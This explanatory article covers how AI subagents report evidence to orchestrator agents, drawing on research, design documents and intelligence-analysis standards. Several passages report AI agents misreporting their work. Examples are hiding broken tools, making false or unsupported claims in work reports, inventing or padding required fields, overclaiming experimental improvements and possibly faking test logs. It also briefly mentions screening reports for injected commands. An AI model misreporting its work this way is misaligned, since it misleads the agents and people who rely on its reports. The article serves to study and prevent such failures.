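# Evidence-carrying reports from subagents to orchestrators

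## Delegation to subagents and the report that comes back

In an evidence-carrying report, one AI agent describes its work to another and attaches to each claim something the recipient can check, such as a quotation with its source location, a record of code changes, a test log or the output of a command. These reports matter in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. The orchestrator usually receives only each subagent's final message and has to decide from it whether the work is sound enough to build on.

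The agents are language models with tools. A language model takes in text and produces text, and engineers measure both in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Each model has a context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. The window has to hold everything the model works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and every file or web page it has opened. A model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something like open a file or run a command. Nothing changes on disk until a separate program, the harness, runs the tool, according to course slides from UT Austin. The harness then feeds the output back as the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops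 the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

The transcript is the complete record of such a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. Transcripts get long, and their length causes problems well before the context window is full. Anthropic describes an effect that engineers call context rot, in which the model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. Part of the reason is that each token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. The decline is gradual and varies between models, but it is a reason to delegate even with larger windows. A subagent can fill its own window with search results and dead ends while keeping them out of the orchestrator's window.

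### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a team wants to upgrade its online shop's payment library from version 3 to version 4. The shop charges customers by calling the library's charge() function, which may work differently in the new version. An orchestrator splits the job among three subagents. Subagent A reads the library's release notes, subagent B changes the code and runs the tests, and subagent C searches the project's code repository for calls to charge().

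In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the orchestrator passes C only the text of an instruction, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. C starts with a fresh context window that holds this instruction, C's own standing prompt, descriptions of its tools and usually the project's general guidance files. The window does not include the orchestrator's conversation or tool results, unless C is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation so far. If the team mentioned an hour ago that some payment code sits in a second folder, a C that is not a fork will have that fact only if the orchestrator wrote it into the instruction.

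C then runs its own loop. It lists folders, searches for the name of the function, opens the files that contain it, and discards a match that turns out to be a comment. When C stops calling tools, its last message becomes its report, and only that message enters the orchestrator's context window.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates the harness's markup or mentions permission settings, then delivers it under a header that marks it as coming from a subagent that has no authority to give instructions or approvals. These measures guard against commands that C may have picked up from a file or web page, but they don't check whether four files really call charge().

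The orchestrator may summarize the report again in its answer to the user. By default, Claude Code also lets subagents create other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. A finding from the lowest layer can therefore be summarized four times before a person reads it.

Anthropic stores the subagent's transcript in a separate file, and the orchestrator can resume most subagents, with their full history, to ask a further question. But the orchestrator has to choose to do this, and it has little reason to when the report reads well.

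### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature, which answers open-ended questions by searching the web and a user's own documents, is an example of this design. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the feature as of June 2025. A lead agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to external memory, because the system truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. It creates subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel. Each subagent runs searches, evaluates the results, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to create more subagents or stop. At the end, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the draft answer to find the specific places that support the answer's claims.

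On an internal evaluation at Anthropic, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In one example, the task was to find all board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The group of agents divided up the companies and completed the task, while the single agent searched one after another and failed. The figure comes from the developer's own test, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Anthropic attributes the advantage mainly to the larger number of tokens that several agents can use on a problem, so the result is little evidence of how well they report to each other.

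At first the lead agent gave subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every instruction has to include an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. In the payment example, subagent C's objective would be to find every call to charge(). The output format might be a list of file paths and line numbers. The guidance would be to run a text search over the whole repository, including scripts, and the boundary would be that C changes nothing.

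An orchestrator can ask for evidence in the output format it gives a subagent. Course slides from UT Austin contrast a vague request ("tell me what matters. Be thorough.") with one that asks for measured costs of agent teams from official Anthropic sources, in at most five claims, each with its web address and the exact passage that supports it. Without such a request, support for a claim may arrive too late for the orchestrator to use. In the Research feature as Anthropic describes it, the citation agent starts after the lead agent has combined the findings and decided to stop, so its citations help the user check the answer but come too late to inform the lead agent's choices.

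### What condensing removes

The purpose of delegating to subagents is to condense material. "The essence of search is compression," Anthropic writes. In its later guide, Anthropic writes that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent uses 50,000 tokens and returns 1,500, 97% of the material does not reach the orchestrator. Ten such subagents would add 15,000 tokens to the orchestrator's context window, instead of the 500,000 they would add if they returned everything.

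The 97% includes most of the evidence that would show whether the other 3% is right. Suppose C's report reads "Four files call charge()." C may have searched the whole repository, searched only one folder and found four files there, or opened two files and guessed the rest from the layout of the project. A language model writes fluent, assured prose whether or not it has looked, so the orchestrator cannot tell from the wording alone which of these C did.

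Summaries lose information about source quality in the same way. Testers of early versions of the Research feature noticed that its agents consistently preferred content farms, pages written to rank high in search engines, over lower-ranked authoritative sources such as academic papers. A summary of a content farm can read as smoothly as a summary of a paper, so a lead agent could hardly tell them apart unless the report named the page.

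When a coding agent's report is wrong, the agent has often made the change it describes but not achieved the result it claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports it sampled. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added calls to set up the tables and stated that this ensured the tables would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined its routine and found that the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The user caught this error by trying the result, but the paper notes that an agent resuming the work in a fresh context relies on the same kind of account, and it may carry the error into its own work.

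Anthropic draws a related distinction between an agent's final message and the outcome in its guidance on testing agents. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A useful report therefore needs to include something that lets the orchestrator check the outcome without taking the subagent's word.

### Checking can cost less than producing

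An evidence-carrying report supplies that connection for each claim. It also marks each statement as observed, if it restates what a tool returned or a source says, or inferred, if the subagent concluded it from its observations. C would return its four file paths with the search command, the folder where it ran and the output. The orchestrator could then repeat the search with one tool call, without opening the files that C read or following its false leads.

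The scheme depends on a report taking less work to check than to produce. Its clearest precedent is proof-carrying code, a technique that lets a computer safely run a program from an untrusted source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to programs that run inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a stray memory access can do great damage. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out more of the theory.

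The consumer of the program first publishes a safety policy, which consists of formal rules on what a program may do (for instance, which memory addresses it may read), a precondition that holds when the program starts, and a postcondition that must hold if it finishes. A simple algorithm then turns the program and the policy into one logical formula, the verification condition. The algorithm goes through the program instruction by instruction, and for every instruction that reads memory, it adds the requirement that the address be permitted. Necula proved that if this formula has a proof and the program starts in a state that meets the precondition, then the program reads only permitted memory and, if it terminates, its final state meets the postcondition.

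The producer has to find the proof and send it with the code. The consumer recomputes the verification condition from the code it received, so a proof about some other program is useless. The consumer then runs a small checker on the proof.

Necula writes that proof checking "is believed to be much easier than proof generation", and presents this general principle as an intuition. To find a proof, the producer must supply an invariant for each loop in the program, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula considers this very hard in the general case. He doubted that this kind of proof search would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped instead for compilers that generate the proof as they translate the code. The checker applies rules so simple that a naive implementation takes a couple of pages. When Necula and Lee tested the method on small programs that filter network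 traffic, a one-time check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran with no further safety checks.

The consumer does not need to know or trust the producer. If someone alters the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe.

A subagent can imitate part of this. If A reads sixty pages to find the one sentence about charge(), it can report the sentence and its location, and the orchestrator can open that one page and check that the sentence is there.

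### Where the analogy stops

Most of the evidence a subagent can attach, such as a quotation, a log or a search result, establishes something narrower than the claim it supports, whereas a valid proof in Necula's sense guarantees the property the consumer cares about. If A quotes the release notes exactly, the orchestrator can confirm that the page contains those words, but the page may describe a test release of version 4 that the makers later changed. B's log can show that every test passed even if the shop has no test for refunds. C's search finds each place where the text "charge(" appears but misses code that calls the function under another name. These gaps can also combine. If B edits only the files that C listed, and no test covers the one that C missed, the upgrade breaks the shop even though all the evidence is genuine.

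Necula's consumer also specifies in advance, in formal logic, what it will accept. Nobody has such a formula for "the upgrade will not break checkout", so someone has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. In these systems the judge is often another language model, which, unlike a proof checker, can misread the evidence.

Agent evidence also lacks the tamper resistance of proof-carrying code. A subagent can write a plausible test log without running any tests, and a false log can do harm. The origin of a log therefore matters a good deal, whereas the consumer of proof-carrying code can ignore where a proof came from.

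Checking a report does not always take less work than doing the task. The orchestrator can quickly confirm that four listed files call charge(), but to confirm that no other file does, it may have to repeat most of C's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for delegation among agents, recommends that the delegating agent size each task beforehand to fit the means of verification it has. For the payment library, the orchestrator would ask B for one change at a time, each with a test that exercises it, instead of asking for the whole upgrade and receiving a single sentence that it is done. The framework also holds an agent accountable for everything it accepted, including the parts it passed on, so an orchestrator that tells the team the upgrade is complete could not blame C for the missing file.

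## What an evidence-carrying report contains

Suppose subagent A has finished with the release notes and reports: "Version 4 changes how charge() takes amounts, so our calls need updating." The orchestrator can believe this sentence or doubt it, but has nothing to check it against. In an evidence-carrying report, A would return a record like this one instead:

| Field | A's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | According to the release notes for version 4.0.0, charge() takes its amount as a whole number of cents. |
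| Label | Observed |
| Pointer | `saved/release-notes-4.0.0.pdf`, page 41, "Breaking changes" |
| Excerpt | "charge() now takes the amount as an integer number of cents. Decimal amounts raise an error." |
| How obtained | Downloaded the file, searched it for "charge", read the section around each of the 7 matches |
| Object and version | Release notes for version 4.0.0, downloaded 6 October 2026 |
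| Coverage | Searched all 60 pages. Did not open the notes for 4.0.1 or the migration guide. |
| Not verified | Whether version 4.0.0 behaves as described; whether the shop passes decimal amounts |

The second half of A's sentence, that the shop's calls need updating, is a separate claim. It depends on how the shop calls charge(), which C is still finding out. A can put it in a second record with the label "inferred" or leave it to the orchestrator.

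### What each field is for

Each record holds one claim, so the orchestrator can accept or reject each claim separately. A loose statement often has to be narrowed before evidence can settle it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only whether emails with attachments that the firm's agent sent to outside addresses in March met version 3 of one approval policy. Readers can see which emails this version leaves out.

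The orchestrator uses the label to decide how to check a statement. It can compare an observed statement with its source, but for an inferred statement it also has to examine the reasoning. Without labels, A's guess about the shop's code seems more credible because it is next to an exact quotation. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes an optional entry for the reasoning, which holds the value the agent read, what the agent compared it with, and why the result supports the claim. It also proposes storing the outcome of any check separately from the claim and its evidence, so a reviewer can search a draft for every claim that failed.

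The excerpt lets the orchestrator judge whether the evidence is relevant without opening the source. The orchestrator can then follow the pointer to confirm that the excerpt is genuine and read the sentences around it. If the report gave only the pointer, the orchestrator would have to guess which statement on page 41 A relied on.

Some claims need more than one pointer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades the work of other agents. Every claim enters SAURON with a type of evidence and a locator, the paper's word for a pointer. The type determines which locators the claim needs. A claim about the order of two events needs exactly two distinct event identifiers, and a claim that an agent's log disagrees with the final state needs a reference to both the log and the state. SAURON rejects a claim with a missing or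 unsuitable locator before it examines the claim itself. Under a rule like this, A could not support a claim that charge() *changed* between versions 3 and 4 by pointing only to version 4's notes, unless those notes also described the old behavior.

The entry on how A obtained the evidence lets the orchestrator repeat the step and consider what that step could have missed. It also separates what A read from what came from its model's training data, since the two can look identical in the report.

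The object-and-version field guards against evidence that is accurate but concerns the wrong version. It matters most when several agents work on the same files. If B edits a file after C has listed it, C's line numbers may no longer lead to the calls. SciTeX Clew's *The verify_claim Consumer Contract*, the documentation of a tool that tracks claims and their source files, describes a record with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. Clew compares the stored hash with the current file, so a mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether the claim was true when the agent made it. To check the claim against an earlier state, the user has to restore that state first.

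The coverage statement shows the orchestrator whether C searched the whole repository or only one folder. The report should also state whether the subagent finished its run. *Status block contract*, a design note for a chain of coding agents, describes an orchestrator that inferred success from a subagent's prose. Subagents that ran out of turns or crashed partway left incomplete files on disk, and the orchestrator passed these files to the next phase as if the work were done. Every subagent in that chain now has to report its run status separately from its verdict on the code. A crashed subagent may not report a status, so the orchestrator has to treat a missing status as a failure.

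The last field, on what remains unverified, also serves as a list of further work. A's entry gives B something to test and C something to look for. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues for also recording trust assumptions, which are what a reader must take for granted for the evidence to count. One of A's assumptions is that the file came from the library's makers. According to UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions are the first things lost when one agent summarizes another's summary, which is a reason to pass the record on as a file.

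Every field costs tokens, and a minor claim may not need all eight.

### Published formats

Published formats contain different parts of this record. UT Austin's course slides include an instruction to return at most five claims, each with its web address and exact passage. This covers the claim, pointer and excerpt. For work on code, UT Austin shows a longer receipt in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Its fields hold a status, the claim, file names with line numbers, the commands the agent ran, open questions, and the path to a longer document. The sample receipt has no excerpt or version, so its pointer to line 18 of a build file will point to the wrong line if someone inserts a line above it.

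*Package the proof*, a tutorial from the web-hosting company Vercel, sets up one agent, the Builder, to change code and another to check the result. For each test it runs, the Builder has to return the exact command, the output and the exit code, a number that is normally zero if the program ended without an error. Vercel asks for the output because a test command can exit with zero after finding no tests to run. The Builder also lists every file it changed and every deviation from the specification. If there were no deviations, it has to return an empty list, because a missing list wouldn't show whether it had considered deviations at all.

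Microsoft's *Full review output format*, for agents that review code, is looser on this point. It includes the file, line range and current code for each problem, but the agent may omit fields that do not apply. If a report has no list of problems outside the scope of the review, the orchestrator cannot tell whether the agent looked for any. The format is stricter about the requirements the code has to meet, each of which gets the status "Implemented", "Partial" or "Not found".

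In *Experiments in Agentic AI, Part III*, Harvey describes moving from free-form notes to structured evidence in a system of agents that answers questions about the Beatles' lyrics. At first, a research agent passed on notes containing quotations, and later agents paraphrased the quotations or reused claims that a reviewing agent had already flagged. Harvey replaced the notes with items that have separate fields for the task, song, quotation and theme. If the research agent finds nothing, it returns an empty list, and the program ignores any output it cannot parse. Another model, the validator, then removes from the draft any sentences that the items do not support.

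In the run that Harvey prints, the validator removed two quotations that the draft credited to "Julia" but the evidence credited to "Baby's in Black". He concludes that the system no longer passes mistakes on silently. But the final report still credits two lines from "Yer Blues" to "For No One". The evidence items may already have had the wrong title. If so, the validator could not have detected the error, because it compares the draft with the items, not the lyrics. Harvey also found that the system reported "limited data" on early albums even though his collection contained every lyric. The search step had missed the relevant lines, so they never became evidence.

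The formats from UT Austin, Vercel and Harvey don't mark which statements were observed and which were inferred. Harvey's items put the theme, which is an interpretation, next to a quotation as if both came from the song. A course, a tutorial and one developer's account are also only examples of practice, and none includes a measured comparison of agents with and without the format.

### Asking for evidence and refusing reports without it

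An orchestrator can ask for all eight fields and still get a paragraph of prose, which nothing prevents it from using. Harvey's program prevents this by rejecting output in the wrong form. Such programs usually compare a report with a schema, a formal description of the required fields and the values each may take. A Go-language package for subagents on pkg.go.dev marks a result as failed if a required field is missing, but keeps the text so that the orchestrator can see what went wrong. UT Austin points out that checking reports this way lets the recipient reject an incomplete one before paying for more model work.

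A provider can also enforce the schema as the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that makes every response follow the developer's schema, so the model cannot leave out a required field or choose a value outside the allowed list.

Both methods check form only. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) tested a schema on 164 variants of three invented records of decisions, such as the release of an image for a campaign. Each variant had one defect. The schema rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the rest. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were empty. Brandes wrote the schema, and a stricter one could require text in every field, but it would accept any text. Brandes defines four mechanical checks in all, and a false record passes all four.

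A program can check more if it follows the pointers. *ProCARE* (2026), which automates studies of real-world data, includes a claim in its final report only if the claim traces back to validated material and its wording matches the strength of the evidence. A descriptive analysis, for example, cannot support a claim about causes. The system deletes unsupported claims or rewrites them as limitations. For A's record, the tracing check would be easy to imitate, since a short program can open page 41 and look for the excerpt. Deciding whether the claim goes beyond the excerpt usually takes a model or a person.

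### When a required field invites invention

The main objection to requiring evidence is that subagents may invent it. If A finds no passage about charge() but has to fill in an excerpt, it may make one up.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this pressure. They gave agents tasks with broken tools or unsuitable files and measured how often the agents answered without reporting the problem. Many tasks demanded a fixed answer format, such as one option from a list or a Python dictionary. They removed this demand for three models that had often hidden problems. In a separate test, they added an instruction not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did not report the problem.

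| Model | Fixed format | Format removed | No honesty instruction | Honesty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

Both changes helped every model, but Kimi K2 still hid the problem in half of its runs with the honesty instruction. The two tests cover different sets of tasks, so the table cannot show which change works better. It is also unclear which tasks the honesty test covers, because the text mentions two types, while the column heading includes the measure for a third, in which agents silently use a substitute file. The sample is small and the models date from 2025.

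The format effect probably arises in part because some formats leave no room to report a failure. An agent that may answer only with a letter from A to D cannot say that the file did not open. The usual reply to the objection is that every field needs a valid value for failure, such as "not found" if the agent looked and found nothing, or "could not run" if a tool failed. This value must differ from a missing field. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of data extraction, separates explicitly empty fields from absent ones, so it can be used to distinguish invented values from omissions. Some software requires a value such as "not found" inside the field because it does not allow optional fields. OpenAI's new structured mode had this restriction in August 2024, as Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs*.

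*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested a format with such a value, which Guo and colleagues did not. Usman gave thirteen models social-media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When a form required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical reaction, it invented them in every trial. When each field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, it invented nothing. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a reaction in 9% of trials, but the rates for the other eleven models ranged from 58% to 100%.

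The type of field also mattered. In a second set of tasks, Usman gave the models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a free-text field. By this measure, the label is the riskiest field in A's record. If "observed" and "inferred" are the only options, an agent with no basis for its claim has to pick a wrong label, so the list needs a third value such as "not established".

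Usman's posts contained no answer, but a subagent more often finds some evidence, though less than the orchestrator asked for. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested this case with eight open-weight models on 558 real documents. When a document held fewer items than the schema's minimum, showing the model that minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Enforcing the minimum raised it to 90.1%, and adding an "N/A" option brought that down only to 51.0%. One model, required to find at least three requests in an email that contained one, added a sentence that asked for nothing and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

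Both additions were in the email. About half of the surplus entries produced when a minimum was shown would pass a check for whether their text appears in the source. An orchestrator that requires three quotations per claim may therefore get three genuine quotations, only one of which is relevant. Setting an upper limit in the schema is safer, and it left the share at 35.7%. Writing "up to" in the request instead, which is closer to UT Austin's "at most five claims", gave 42.7%.

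When the researchers added a line saying that fewer items were fine, the padding disappeared on average, but the share of true items that the models left out rose from 17.0% to 24.3%. If "not found" is the easiest answer, some agents will give it too early. A "not found" entry should therefore include evidence, like any other entry, such as the search the agent ran or the error message it received.

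Letting the subagent reason in prose before it fills in the record may also help. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that structured output lowers accuracy in most open-weight models, and that reasoning freely first recovers most of the loss. Recent closed models lose almost nothing. But free reasoning may not prevent padding. When Barali and Paudel turned on reasoning in one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the share of its lists with too many entries rose from 43–47% to 81–83%, although its reasoning usually included a statement that the document held too few items.

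If code rejects incomplete reports, the retry can bring the problem back. Many programs send a rejected answer back to the model with the validation error. When Barali and Paudel did this once with the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had left short of the minimum, the share with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. The error message had only repeated the requirement. If A's record arrives without an excerpt, the harness should reply that "not found" and "could not open" are acceptable entries, though the study did not test such a message. The orchestrator then has to accept a report with either entry. UT Austin counts a partial result as valid if its status and open questions state exactly what remains. If the library's website is down, a complete report from A has "could not open" in the excerpt field, gives the server's error message as evidence, and lists the question about charge() as open.

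## Separating what was observed from what was inferred

A subagent can usually tell whether a statement is observed or inferred by trying to restate it as "this tool returned this" or "this source says this". If the statement needs a premise that the tool output or source does not supply, it is inferred, and the report should name that premise. The label depends on how the agent reached the statement, not on whether the statement is true. A correct guess is still inferred, and "The release notes say that decimal amounts raise an error" is observed even if the notes are wrong.

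Reports often mix observations with inferences. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes agents that investigate computer system failures for an orchestrator. Such an agent may report that a processor was more than 95% busy, which a monitoring tool measured, and that this probably slowed another service, which the agent inferred.

The mixing can happen within one sentence. Suppose B installs version 4, runs the tests and reports: "The checkout test fails because version 4 no longer accepts decimal amounts, so converting them to cents will fix it." This sentence contains five claims:

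| Claim | Label | Basis, or premise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout test failed with the message "amount must be an integer". | Observed | Output of the test command |
| According to the release notes, decimal amounts raise an error in version 4. | Observed | A's record, page 41 |
| Version 3 accepted decimal amounts. | Inferred | The shop passed the same amounts to version 3, and checkout worked |
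| A decimal amount passed to charge() caused the failure. | Inferred | The message came from charge() and not from some other function that checks amounts |
| Converting the amounts to cents will make the test pass. | Inferred | No second fault lies behind the first |

The third claim is easy to miss because only the words "no longer" imply it. B could turn it into an observation by running the test with version 3. To check the fourth, B could read the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error) and see whether charge() raised the error.

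### Hard cases

Suppose C's search prints 14 matching lines and C reports that the code calls charge() 14 times. If C counted the lines itself, the number depends on C having counted correctly, and language models can miscount long lists. C can avoid this by having a command count the lines. But "the search returned 14 lines" is a different claim from "the repository contains 14 calls", since one line may be a comment and another may hold two calls.

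The wording of a tool's output affects whether agents separate what they observed from what they inferred. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared misleading and clear wording in the output of tools that search an archive. Graders accepted the claim that "the search returned 20" but not a claim about the total in the whole archive. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62–100% of answers, depending on the type of error. Clear wording cut this to 8% for errors about scope, 0% for errors about completeness and 20% for estimates presented without their uncertainty. It hardly helped with identifiers, as agents still presented a document's identifier as a scan's in 94% of answers, even though the tool had tagged it as a document. So a team can prevent some, but not all, false "observed" labels by rewriting what its tools print.

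A paraphrase counts as observed only if it says no more than the source. If the release notes specify "an integer number of cents", A can report "charge() takes whole cents" as observed, but not "The shop must convert its prices", because the notes don't mention the shop. A paraphrase must also keep the source's qualifications, so if the notes said that decimal amounts *may* raise an error, A could not report that they do. A is a poor judge of its own paraphrases, so the report should keep the excerpt next to each one.

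An omission from a document is weaker evidence than an explicit statement in it. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose that an agent grade the evidence for a claim and the evidence against it separately, each as absent, weak or strong. In their invented example, an agent reads code that uses payment details without checking them, which is strong evidence that the check is missing. The documentation of a signature library doesn't mention whether the library covers certain fields, which is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the library may cover them anyway. Mitchell and Wang have not yet built or tested the system.

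A tool may contain a language model. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) divides tools into observers, such as database queries, computations, such as sorting, and generators, which return a model's text. If a generator returns "High risk", the agent has observed the tool's output, not a risk. The same applies to reports between agents. When C reports four files, the orchestrator has observed only C's report. If it then tells B that four files call charge(), it presents C's claim as an established fact. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens to uncertain results. The format requires a single answer, so an agent picks one while still unsure, and the next agent builds on it as if it were settled. This is another reason to pass on C's whole record.

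Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that one model's approval of another's claim adds no evidence. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments. By their own definition, though, a reviewer who opens the log and finds a line that contradicts the claim does add evidence, because the line is a new observation.

An agent observes an error message but almost always infers its cause. "Connection refused" can mean that the server is down, the address is wrong, or a firewall is blocking the request. To name one as the cause, the agent needs evidence that rules out the others. The best evidence usually comes from changing only the suspected cause and running the same command again.

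When a test passes, B has observed only that it passed once on this version of the code. To conclude that the fix works, B must assume that the test failed before the change, that it exercises the fault, that it would pass again, and that the change broke nothing else. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the agent ran no test before claiming that it had repaired a database.

Repetition matters most when results vary by chance. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents' verdicts on their own experiments. On one of its benchmarks, agents claimed improvements several times more often than they occurred, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did. The agents then based 194 of 324 follow-up experiments on improvements that were not real.

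Agents seem to make fewer unsupported claims when they decide beforehand what would count as success. *HydroMind* (2026) tested one model under three harnesses on four questions about models of water flow, and the model made 84 claims in all. With a general harness, 30% of the claims did not hold on recheck, and all of the failed claims presented random variation as a definite difference. With a harness that also kept the code and settings behind each claim, 20% failed. When the harness also had the agent write down acceptance criteria before it saw the final results, 5% failed. There were too few claims per harness for the exact percentages to mean much, but keeping full records alone left most of the problem in place.

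### The precedent in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, since officials may act on a report without seeing the intercepts or interviews behind it. According to the US National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs contained statements of confidence that it did not explain. In 2004, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require intelligence agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis. The directive ICD 203 put the requirement into practice in 2007.

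The 2015 version of *Analytic Standards* is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the directive, analysts should distinguish statements that convey "underlying intelligence information" from those that convey assumptions or judgments. It defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. The premises that connect an observation to an inference therefore have their own category.

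Analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should also explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. B could write, "I assume that charge() raised the error. If another function raised it, converting the amounts may not help. A stack trace without charge() in it would show that my assumption is wrong."

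ODNI also separates an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. B might judge the fix "very likely" to work (80–95% on the directive's scale) but have low confidence in that judgment because it has read only one of the four files.

Some software projects now require subagents to label the basis for their outputs. greenbee-ai's *Subagent Roles and Output Contracts*, from a small project, requires them to tag each output as based on the repository, an external source or an assumption. Each assumption must include a description of its risk, and the orchestrator may not act on it until it is reclassified under one of the other two tags. The contract gives unsupported inferences and assumptions the same tag, so the tag doesn't distinguish a conclusion from the premise behind it.

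Intelligence agencies use regular reviews as well as labels. ODNI requires every agency to review its reports against the standards, so someone other than the analyst checks whether a stated "fact" was really a judgment.

### Log entries and reasoning in separate fields

Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, tests its devices every night, and when a test fails, engineers search the logs for the cause. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a system that searches the logs and writes a report. One was a single agent, and the other was an orchestrator with four subagents that fetched the test data, identified the devices, analyzed the logs and wrote the report. Both versions used GPT-5.4.

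The report has an evidence field for the relevant log entries and a separate field for reasoning steps, which explain how the agent interpreted those entries. Other fields hold the likely cause, the agent's confidence, suggested next steps, unverified assumptions and limitations.

Six Westermo employees rated reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes. They repeatedly named the evidence field as one of the most valuable, because it directed them to relevant log entries even when they rejected the proposed cause. They also liked the next steps, but found the written-out reasoning unnatural and the confidence value hard to interpret. Even with separate fields, wrong timestamps in the evidence could make log entries hard to find, and participants warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion can keep influencing an investigation. One said that if the agent calls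 something normal, "you might not even think about looking there."

Jansson and colleagues also ran each version 30 times on each failure, for 120 runs. The participants saw no consistent difference in quality between the two, but the single agent took about 40 seconds per report and the group about 130. The single agent reached the same conclusion more consistently, but the study had no independently established causes to compare with, so it may have been consistently wrong.

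The study gives modest support for keeping evidence apart from interpretation. Readers could use one and discard the other, which would have been harder if both were in a single paragraph. But nobody compared these reports with ones that lacked separate fields, and the readers were experienced engineers who could judge a log entry for themselves. They also suggested hiding the assumptions at first because they were less relevant, which is nearly the opposite of the ICD 203 standard. An orchestrator without years of experience with the equipment probably needs the assumptions more than these engineers did.

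### PRIME: refusing conclusions without evidence

At Westermo, nothing stopped the agent from stating a cause that its evidence did not support. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, published in October 2026, add a program that does. Their system is for reviews with explicit requirements, and their example is a company that receives reports of software vulnerabilities. The company accepts a report for investigation if it has a description and also either (a) a severity rating and a security advisory that a curator has reviewed, or (b) a link to a published advisory. Each sufficient combination of checks is an evidence route. PRIME works as follows:

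1. Before any checking, PRIME fixes the routes for every possible conclusion, from weak ones ("the report has a description") to strong ones ("the report is ready for investigation"). It sees only the requirements at this point, not the data, and it locks the routes before it allows the first check. A failed check therefore can't lead to looser rules.
2. The agent chooses which checks to run. A separate program, the runtime, records each result in a ledger, where every condition is true, false or still unknown.
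3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime looks for a route to this conclusion, or to a stronger one, on which the ledger establishes every condition. If there is none, it refuses.
4. The runtime also tells the agent which open checks could still justify a stronger conclusion within the remaining budget. If the curator's review is missing, it directs the agent to the advisory link.
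5. If the agent stops too early, the runtime can run the remaining checks itself. It then writes the result from fixed templates, so the model has no free text in which to exaggerate.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The agent, a Qwen2.5-32B model, could make up to 20 tool requests per task. It could score up to 100 points per task, based on the strongest justified conclusion it reported. The highest possible average was 59.2 because many records did not justify a conclusion worth 100 points.

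| Agent | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the requirements and its own ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
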